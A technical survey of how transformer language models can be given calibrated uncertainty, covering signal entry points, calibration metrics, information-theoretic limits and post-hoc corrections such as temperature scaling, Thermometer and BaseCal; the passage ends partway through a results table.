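# Methods for giving transformer language models calibrated uncertainty at the input, hidden and output stages

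## Where an uncertainty signal can enter a transformer, and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The probabilities provide a measure of the model's confidence, and its written answers can also include a stated confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Current models are often miscalibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a stated confidence of about 98%, while about 82% of its answers were right.

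One family of methods gives the network a signal of how uncertain something is, such as its own draft answer or a document in its prompt. The signal helps only if it carries information about correctness and the rest of the network uses it. A model's hidden states may already contain this information while its output fails to reflect it (a reading failure), in which case adding more of the same information may change nothing.

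### One question on its way through the network

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives this example of a multiple-choice question from its tests: who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? The question has four numbered options, and the correct one is number 2, Sugeno.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An uncertainty signal can enter at this stage as ordinary text in the prompt, such as a note that a quoted web page comes from a site that is right 60% of the time. This requires no access to the network's internals, but the other sentences in the prompt also influence the output and can weaken the note's effect.

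Each token then becomes an embedding, a long vector of numbers from a learned table. Normally one token gives one vector. A soft token blends several:

$$e = \sum_k p_k E_k$$

Here $E_k$ is the embedding of candidate token $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. If "2" has probability 0.7 and "3" has probability 0.3, the network receives 0.7 times the embedding of "2" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "3". Ordinary training contains no such mixtures, so later layers may not process them as uncertainty between two answers.

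From here on the network works in layers, often several dozen. In the attention part of a layer, each token position draws information from earlier positions. If $s_{ij}$ is the raw score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + m_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + m_{ik})}$$

The term $m_{ij}$ is the attention mask. A value of zero leaves the attention score unchanged, and minus infinity blocks position $j$ completely. Values in between give a graded signal, since adding $\log w$ multiplies the softmax numerator by $w$. Suppose a doubtful document receives 0.4 of the attention and $w$ is 0.5. Its share drops to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 rather than 0.2, because the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

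Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector at every token position, and an extra vector can join the sum. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add in this way to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Kumaran and colleagues built one for Google's Gemma 3 27B from questions that the model had answered correctly. They took 25 on which its confidence in the best option far exceeded its confidence in abstaining, and 25 on which the margin was small. They averaged the residual stream over each group and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one. After scaling the difference $v$ to 3% of the stream's size, they added it at a given layer:

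$$\tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 0.5 to 2, and reversing the sign of $v$ gave a vector for low confidence. Random noise can enter at the same place, and comparing several runs with different noise shows how stable an answer is.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score $z_k$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those into probabilities:

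$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 by default, and a larger value flattens the distribution. If the logit for "2" is two higher than the logit for "3" and other tokens have negligible probability, "2" has a probability of 88% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2. Temperature scaling fits a single $\tau$ on held-out questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a $\tau$ of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its raw probabilities were far too extreme.

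An output mask sets some logits to minus infinity so that the model cannot choose those tokens. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, let small models reason in free text about a multiple-choice question, appended the words "Final answer:" and then allowed only the letters A to D, so the models had to give a letter even if their reasoning didn't support one.

Finally, the software samples a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so anything the model writes about its own certainty becomes input for all later tokens.

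### Where the signal comes from

Some signals come from the model itself. The one that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and often corrected for length so that long answers do not look doubtful merely because they are long. Another is verbalized confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) traces that practice to 2022 papers by Stephanie Lin, Sabrina Mielke, Saurav Kadavath and their co-authors. Its own prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, comes from a 2023 paper by Katherine Tian and colleagues.

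Token probabilities have an awkward property: they split over wordings. "Sugeno" and "It was Sugeno" compete for probability although they agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to catch arbitrary wrong answers, measures the spread over meanings instead. The procedure samples several answers to the same question, and a second model checks them in pairs. Two answers join one cluster when each entails the other; *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions. With $p_c$ as the share of samples in cluster $c$,

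$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Five samples that all agree give zero. A split of three to two gives 0.97 bits, and five different answers give the maximum of 2.32. (Some versions weight each sample by its probability instead of counting samples.)

Semantic entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which is a serious gap. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), it barely separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. TruthfulQA is close to a worst case because its questions about common misconceptions target errors that models make confidently.

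A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a network's hidden states. To get one for correctness, they record the residual stream $r$ on many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the weights $w$ and $b$ in

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot r + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Whether the network uses it is another matter: in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the direction that encodes accuracy lies almost at a right angle to the one for stated confidence.

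Other signals come from outside the model, such as a website's record of errors, a tool's failure rate, or the past accuracy of another agent whose message appears in the prompt. Sampling the model again will not reveal these unless its training covered the source. *CoE* (2026) addresses a related case, in which several models each have low semantic entropy but give different answers. Each model's own signal then indicates certainty, and only comparing the models reveals the conflict.

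Uncertainty signals also differ in what they measure. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is right and "uncertainty" for the spread of belief over all possible answers. In these terms, token probability measures confidence and semantic entropy measures uncertainty. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, and more data or better retrieval can reduce it. It is aleatoric when it comes from the input itself, such as an ambiguous question, and further training does not remove it. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods only partly separate the two, because vague prompts, random sampling and multiple valid answers affect both.

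### Measuring calibration and discrimination

All the standard measures need the same two inputs for each answer: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

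For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 42 of the first group (70%) and 24 of the second (60%) are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are of little use. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 answers right and gives each one 70% confidence. All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so the ECE is zero. But the scores are all the same, so they don't help find the 30 wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) both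 make this point.

This model lacks discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The always-70% model gets 0.5, the same as chance, and the earlier set of 100 answers gets 0.55. The 66 right and 34 wrong answers in that set form 2,244 pairs; the right answer has higher confidence in 672 of them and ties in 1,140. Relabelling the 90% answers as 70% would bring the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.55, because the order of the answers would stay the same.

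The Brier score is the mean of $(c_i - y_i)^2$, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best expected score goes to a forecaster who reports the true probability. When all answers in a bin share one confidence, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{acc}_m(1 - \text{acc}_m)$$

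For the 100 answers, this is 0.024 + 0.222 = 0.246. The first term measures miscalibration. The second shrinks when the bins separate right answers from wrong ones, but also when the model is right more often. The always-70% model scores 0.21, better than the model with some discrimination, partly because it got four more answers right.

That mixture matters for reading *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ranked the stated confidence of 15 frontier models by Brier score on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, is not the best calibrated. But Gemini and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for that conclusion. A firmer result is that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among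 four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

In selective prediction, the model answers when its confidence clears a threshold and abstains otherwise, which trades coverage (the share of questions it answers) for accuracy. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the 100-answer example would keep 60 answers and raise its accuracy from 66% to 70%. The model that always reports 70% confidence would answer either every question or none, whatever the threshold.

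A frontier model showed the opposite profile in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, then tried to resolve them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was very poor at 0.513, while the AUROC was respectable at 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. These forecasts would have helped someone decide where to spend computing time, although the AUROC is a rough estimate because it rests on only nine successes.

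Developers rarely report figures like these. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Why token probability, stated confidence and abstention disagree

Token probability, stated confidence and abstention all seem to express how sure the model is, but they come from different steps of the computation. Token probability comes from the logits at the answer's token positions. A stated "80%" is sampled text, from a later position and often in reply to a different instruction. Abstention is also a choice between tokens, and it depends on how the prompt describes the consequences of a mistake. Stated and token probabilities can differ even when the prompt gives the correct value. Hu and colleagues describe models that correctly repeat that a coin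 lands heads with probability 0.7 but assign "heads" and "tails" probabilities that don't match it.

Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the split in an audit of December 2026. Their main results cover five open models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, with five versions of each prompt and 500 questions per combination. They read token confidence from a one-token answer, as the letter's share of the probability on all valid letters, and then asked the model in a follow-up for its confidence as a decimal. The gap was widest on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question:

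| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Llama's token probabilities were fairly close to calibrated on questions where its stated confidence was 60 points too high. On the four easier benchmarks, the difference in calibration was usually near zero or favoured stated confidence. A plausible reason is that stated confidence varies little. Wang and colleagues found that three open models gave fewer than 5% of their responses a confidence below 50% on a set of mathematics problems, and that confidence stayed high on wrong answers too. Confidence that is always high will be close to accuracy on an easy test but far above it on a hard one. *Equal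 Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. In African languages, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.561, against 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal.

Sometimes a model gives no readable confidence to score. On SST-2, a sentiment classification test, Mistral-7B gave one for 0.2% of the questions under one prompt wording and for 94% or more under three others.

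Calibration results for token probability also depend on how that probability is computed. When Karmakar and Chatterjee replaced the answer letter's share among valid letters with its raw probability, the ECE changed by 0.149 on average, and for Mistral-7B in one setting it went from 0.066 to 0.891. An output mask also changes the ECE, since it redistributes the probability of the tokens it removes. The surrounding text matters as much. Kim and Kang held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probability. The mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 under the prompt that had produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, passing the 0.702 of stated confidence. The better-calibrated signal changed in eight of 20 model-dataset pairs. So a claim that one signal is better than the other means little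 without the exact prompt.

Whether a model abstains depends on both its confidence and a threshold that can vary, so two models with identical confidence can abstain at very different rates. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fifth option for abstaining and advised it that it was better to be "safe than sorry", it abstained on 56.6% of questions, and accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 77%. In another test, the prompt stated the threshold. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find better wording.

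Stated confidence may track a model's decision to answer or abstain more closely than it tracks correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. On average, stated confidence predicted that decision with an AUROC 0.16 higher than it predicted correctness. Token probability showed no such difference. For four models that answer without a reasoning trace, he then removed from stated confidence everything it shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at chance (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer.

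The case is less clear for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. In four of seven comparisons, their stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than token probability did. Kumaran attributes this to the uncertainty being spread over the whole reasoning trace, so that the probability of the final answer token captures only a small part of it.

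## Mathematical arguments about what an added signal can contribute

After a model answers a question, software can compute a confidence score from the model's hidden state and feed the score back into the network. The score adds no information beyond what is in the hidden state, because the hidden state determines it. But the score may still improve the performance of a network that can extract only some of the information in its hidden state.

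### A signal computed from the hidden state adds no information

Let $C$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $H$ be the hidden state, here the residual stream at one token position. The mutual information $I(C; H)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $H$ reduces the uncertainty about $C$. Now add a signal $S = g(H)$, such as the output of a probe. The chain rule of information theory splits the information in the pair into two parts:

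$$I(C; H, S) = I(C; H) + I(C; S \mid H)$$

The last term is what $S$ tells someone who already knows $H$. That person can compute $g(H)$ and so learns nothing from $S$. The term is zero, which leaves

$$I(C; H, S) = I(C; H)$$

The last term is still zero if $S$ also depends on random noise unrelated to $C$.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applies the same reasoning to the whole path from the prompt $X$ through the internal state $T$ to the generated text $\hat{Y}$. If $Y$ is the correct output and $\phi$ is anything computed from the text, such as a stated confidence, then

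$$I(\phi(\hat{Y}); Y) \le I(T; Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

By the data processing inequality, each step can lose information about the correct output but cannot add any. This holds for every architecture and model size.

The limit does not apply to an external signal. Suppose a model reports a temperature from a weather tool whose reply looks the same whether or not its sensor is stuck. The hidden state is then also the same in both cases, and the reported temperature is right 70% of the time overall. A maintenance log outside the prompt splits the cases into two equal groups. The temperature is right 90% of the time if an engineer checked the sensor recently and 50% of the time otherwise. The log reduces the average uncertainty about correctness from 0.88 bits to 0.73, and no processing of the hidden state could supply those 0.15 bits of information. Majumdar proves that retrieved documents and tool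 results likewise raise the ceiling on reliability, in proportion to the information they add to the prompt about the correct output.

A signal can also come from computation beyond a single forward pass. Semantic entropy, for example, depends on all the answers the model might have given. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) describes these answers as a tree in which every branch is a choice of next token. One forward pass gives the probabilities of the branches at one node. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of one that OpenAI uses, allows around $10^{53}$ sequences of ten tokens, so researchers estimate the spread of answers by sampling. Adding up the token entropies along one answer is a poor substitute for sampling. If a model starts with "foo" 49% of the time and "bar" 49% of the time, the sum for an answer that starts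 with "foo" leaves out everything that could have followed "bar".

Sampling is only a partial exception to the equality. The samples depend only on the prompt, the fixed weights and random draws, so they give a reader with unlimited computing power no information about correctness beyond what the prompt and answer provide. They can restore information that a single hidden vector has lost. If the vector still uniquely determines the prompt and answer, sampling adds zero bits, and it helps by turning information that is hard to extract into a number that is easy to use.

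### A limited reader can gain from a redundant copy

Mutual information does not measure how hard it is to extract information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that replacing each sentence with its own serial number would preserve all its mutual information with any property of the sentence, although the numbers would be of little use. The same problem arises when predicting whether a model's answer is correct. If every question in a test produces its own hidden vector and has one fixed answer, the vector determines whether the model's answer is right. A complete table of vectors and outcomes would make any further signal, internal or external, unnecessary, but no real network has such a table.

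Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore defined usable information, or V-information. It measures how much a reader can learn from $X$ when it must choose its prediction rule from a limited family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid X)$$

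$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[X](C)\bigr]$$

Here $f[X](C)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true outcome given $X$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is an entropy (not a hidden state), defined as the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family can reach. Usable information is the drop in that loss when $X is provided. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. The family must also allow rules to ignore $X$, so usable information is never negative.

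Encryption shows the difference between mutual information and usable information. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. For a reader limited to ordinary language processing, the encrypted version has almost no usable information, while the plain version has plenty. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the more cautious claim that computation makes existing information easier to use, and that the inequality still holds for mutual information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training data. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a game alone, although by Shannon's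 measure it had learned almost nothing.

For an added signal, the relevant quantity is the usable information it contributes to a reader that already has the hidden state. Hewitt and colleagues define this as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to C \mid H) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid H) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid H, S)$$

They estimate it by training one probe on both inputs and another with zeros in place of the signal, then subtracting.

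An added signal can contribute usable information even when its mutual information with correctness, given the hidden state, is zero. Suppose a question has two possible answers. One coordinate of the hidden state, $h_1$, is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the model's memory supports, and $h_2$ does the same for a retrieved document. All four combinations are equally common, and the model is right exactly when the two agree. A linear classifier given only $h_1$ and $h_2$ can do no better than predict 50% every time, a loss of one bit. Adding the product $S = h_1 h_2$, which is +1 when they agree and −1 otherwise, can reduce the loss to zero. The signal then contributes a full bit of usable information, even though it can be computed from the hidden state. A weighted sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ would contribute nothing, because a linear classifier can already compute it.

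Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that repeating information already in the prompt can help a real model. Their prompts assigned a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and then asked for the first key's word. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 right. When they restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, it got 399 right. The copies may have helped by making the assignment easier to read, but they may also have replaced information that had faded from the hidden state over the distance, and they put the right word close to the question, where a bias towards recent text would favour it.

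Usable information can also overstate how much an added signal helps a deployed model. Its definition assumes the best rule in the family, which in practice means training a predictor after adding the signal. A deployed network is one fixed rule, and its predictions may not improve, or may get worse, when given a signal that would help a retrained network.

### A fixed readout responds only to some directions

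The last step of a transformer makes this concrete. Leaving normalization aside for now, each logit is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ with a readout vector for that token. A choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, call this difference the margin, and it is also a dot product, $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is one readout vector minus the other. Adding a signal of size $s$ along direction $u$ gives

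$$w \cdot (h + su) = w \cdot h + s\,(w \cdot u)$$

If the margin between two answers is measured along $w = (1, 0)$ and the signal is added along $u = (0, 1)$, then $w \cdot u = 0$. A hidden state of (2, 5) has a margin of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for the first answer. A signal of 0.9 moves the state to (2, 5.9) and leaves the margin at 2. The probability would stay at 88% even if the signal perfectly indicated whether the answer is right and a probe could read it from the second coordinate.

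The margin would rise by $0.6s$ with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and fall by $0.6s$ with $u = (-0.6, 0.8)$, so in the second case a signal meant to raise confidence in the first answer would lower it.

A readout can also point in the right direction but have the wrong threshold. If valid cases have margins around 6 and invalid ones around 4, the margin separates them well, but a model that answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero will answer "yes" every time. Subtracting 5 from every margin fixes this. Villuri and colleagues distinguish this fault from a readout that misses the relevant direction, which adding a constant cannot fix, and from a hidden state that lacks the information. In their test of a small model on logical conclusions, the threshold was the main fault, and correcting it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

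### Normalization, later layers and training can change the result

Transformers normally rescale the residual stream before the final readout. One common method, LayerNorm, computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant $\epsilon$ for stability), and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry. The division lets a signal affect the output even when $w \cdot u = 0$. In a simplified version that only divides by the vector's length, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0). Adding a signal of 4 along (0, 1) gives (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The margin for $w = (1, 0)$ drops from 1 to 0.6. If every readout vector has a zero second coordinate, all logits shrink by the same factor, which has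 the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.67. A signal of −4 would shrink them equally, so a code that used positive numbers for confidence and negative ones for doubt would lower confidence in both cases.

Trained models adjust their confidence through the LayerNorm scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and several other models that write almost entirely to directions the readout barely uses. In GPT-2 Small, they fixed each of six such neurons at its average activity and measured the change in loss, first letting the LayerNorm scale respond and then holding it constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and for some neurons most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference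 Time* (2025) provides a direct check by showing that disabling the same kind of neuron hardly changes the loss in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. These neurons can change calibration because they make the probabilities more or less extreme, with little effect on which token ranks first.

A signal that enters at an earlier layer also passes through nonlinear functions. Suppose a later unit adds $\max(0, h_2 - 1)$ to the first coordinate. Raising $h_2$ from 0 to 0.5 then has no effect, while raising it to 3 increases the margin by 2. The signal can also change attention, since later layers compute their attention scores from the residual stream.

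Further training can change the readout itself. Suppose a readout predicts a probability $p$ that the answer is right, and developers train it with log loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight on $s$ is the average of $(p - C)s$. In the weather example, let $s$ be +1 for recently checked sensors and −1 for the others, and let the readout start by ignoring $s$ and predicting 70% for both. The slope is

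$$0.5 \times (0.7 - 0.9) \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.7 - 0.5) \times (-1) = -0.2$$

A negative slope means a larger weight lowers the loss, so training makes the readout start using the signal. If the signal were unrelated to the remaining errors, the slope would be zero and the weight would not change.

### Three conditions for a signal to help

An added signal can be expected to improve calibration if it meets three conditions.

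The signal must carry information about correctness that the network's output does not already reflect. This can be new information, like the maintenance log, or a more usable form of what the hidden state contains. Researchers can test for it by comparing the signal with labels for right and wrong answers.

An added signal is useful only if some path leads from the point where it enters to the output, and the later layers can process it in the form in which it arrives. A signal that works as text in the prompt may fail as a vector in the residual stream.

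Training favors using an added signal to improve calibration if miscalibration raises the loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when remapping its predicted probabilities cannot lower its expected loss. For example, if a model's 70% answers are right 60% of the time, lowering them to 60% cuts the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. However, the model must be able to make the adjustment, and the paper gives a case in which even the best logistic regression is badly miscalibrated.

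Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this result from single predictions to the meaning of whole answers. They predict that models trained only to continue text will be calibrated if they can predict the distribution of their own answers before writing. Their more than 650 experiments largely support this. Such models were nearly always calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, where the final answer is hard to predict in advance. In one family of models, calibration was also much worse after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair and does not penalize miscalibration the way training to continue text does.

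The theory behind that prediction is not fully proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment would reduce its loss, but they assume that pretraining finds all the adjustments that are easy to learn. The effect of a signal added after training is even less certain, because billions of learned weights determine whether a path to the output exists and whether the model has learned to use it for this purpose. A failed experiment can settle the question only if it also checks whether the signal was informative and whether it reached the later layers.

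## Benchmark tests of adjusting output scores and masks

A correction applied after the last layer takes effect even if the network could not have used it. Software changes the finished logits and recomputes the probabilities without changing the model's weights. Finding the right correction for each answer is hard, because identical logits can produce a justified 90% probability for one answer and an unjustified 90% for another.

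### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $\tau$ before the softmax. To fit $\tau$, developers take held-out questions with known answers, record the model's logits once, and look for the value that makes the right answers most likely:

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\min_{\tau > 0} \; -\sum_n \log p_{y_n}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{y_n}(\tau)$ is the probability of the right answer to question $n$ at temperature $\tau$. The loss is largest when the model gives the right answer almost no probability, so an overconfident model gets a $\tau$ above 1.

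Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so it changes the probabilities but not their order. Three tokens with logits (2, 1, 0) have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the logits become (1, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A model that always picks the top token therefore gives the same answers, with the same accuracy, at every temperature. If there are only two options, the order of the questions by confidence also stays the same, so AUROC cannot improve. With more options, AUROC can shift a little, because the new top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options.

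A single temperature cannot correct errors that differ from question to question. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions, each with two options, and gives every answer a probability of 88%. It gets 88 of the history questions right but only 60 of the law questions. History needs no correction, and law needs a temperature of 4.9. Fitting one temperature to all 200 questions gives 1.9, which lowers every confidence to 74%. That matches the overall accuracy, so the ECE over all the questions is zero, although the confidence is 14 points too low for history and 14 points too high for law.

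Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that a temperature suited to one dataset can work poorly on another. They trained BERT, an early transformer, to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options. On other questions from the same dataset, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.025 to 0.009. On HellaSWAG, a harder dataset that exploits the statistical biases of such models, the same temperature left the ECE at 0.13. The best temperature was 0.99 for the first dataset and 3.61 for HellaSWAG.

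Even so, temperature scaling is a hard baseline to beat. It also outperforms methods that add noise inside the network when the test questions are like those used for fitting.

### Predicting a temperature for each task

If the best temperature depends on the task, a developer needs labelled answers for every new task, which are often unavailable. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small auxiliary network to predict the temperature from the questions alone. For each question $x_n$, it takes the language model's final hidden state $\phi(x_n)$ and outputs a positive number. The mean over the task's $N$ questions is the temperature for all of them:

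$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi(\phi(x_n))$$

The auxiliary network $\psi$ learns from other tasks that do have labels. Each training step draws a batch of questions from one task, averages the predicted temperatures, applies the average to the logits and adjusts $\psi$ to lower the log loss on the right answers.

The main test used LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Shen and colleagues trained Thermometer on 56 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every subject. The mean ECE was 0.260 without correction and 0.078 with Thermometer. A single temperature fitted on the other 56 subjects gave 0.119, and one fitted with labelled answers from the test subject itself gave 0.062. Stated confidence did worse than the uncorrected probabilities, at 0.315. The single shared temperature therefore achieved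 most of the improvement, and adapting it to each subject with Thermometer closed about 70% of the remaining gap to the temperature fitted on the test subject's labels.

Thermometer's advantage over a shared temperature was less clear elsewhere. On 23 more varied BIG-bench tasks, the difference between the two was within noise for LLaMA, although Thermometer did better on 20 of the 23 with FLAN-T5-XL. For free-form answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and calibrated the probability of "Yes". Over six datasets, Thermometer lowered the ECE from 0.127 to 0.065, compared with 0.071 for the shared temperature. Once a developer has about 30 labelled examples from the new task, ordinary temperature scaling performs about as well as Thermometer.

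Shen and colleagues also let the auxiliary network give each question its own temperature, which should improve calibration if the network can identify which answers deserve less confidence. Calibration was slightly but consistently worse than with the average temperature. The hidden states seem to have given this network usable information about how overconfident the model was on a subject, but little about single questions.

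### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models are often well calibrated on short answers and that the further training can make their calibration worse. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the base model as a reference for correcting the chat model, without any labelled answers.

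Their first procedure, ReEval, lets the chat model answer and then runs the base model over the same question and answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This procedure needs a second large model every time it is used. The other procedure, Proj, replaces most of that model with a linear map. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same questions and answers, recorded the final hidden states, and fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that $W h_{\text{chat}} + b$ was as close as possible to $h_{\text{base}}$. At inference, Proj applies the map to the chat model's hidden states, passes the results through the base model's output layer, and averages the token probabilities as before.

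They tested three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU and on four sets of factual questions with free-form answers. These are the ECEs for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
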